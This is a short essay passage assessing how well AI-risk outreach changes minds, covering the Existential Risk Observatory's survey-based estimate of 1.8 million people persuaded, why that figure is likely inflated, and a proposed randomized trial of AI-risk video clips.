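The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure how often its material changes people's minds, which is a different result from getting them to send an email. Its founder wrote under the same post that, on average, 22 percent of people in its surveys changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its material, and that the change persisted. From this he estimated that the group had changed the minds of 1.8 million people.

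The survey result is encouraging, but the total is probably much too high. It is based mostly on circulation figures, and people skip most of the articles in a newspaper they buy, whereas people in a survey look at what the researchers give them. A survey about clips would have the same problem, because viewers can swipe away in a real feed.

80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading its website. Researchers could try to narrow that range for clips by randomly assigning people to see AI-risk clips in an ordinary feed, a long video or neither, then checking a month later what they believed and whether they had acted on it.
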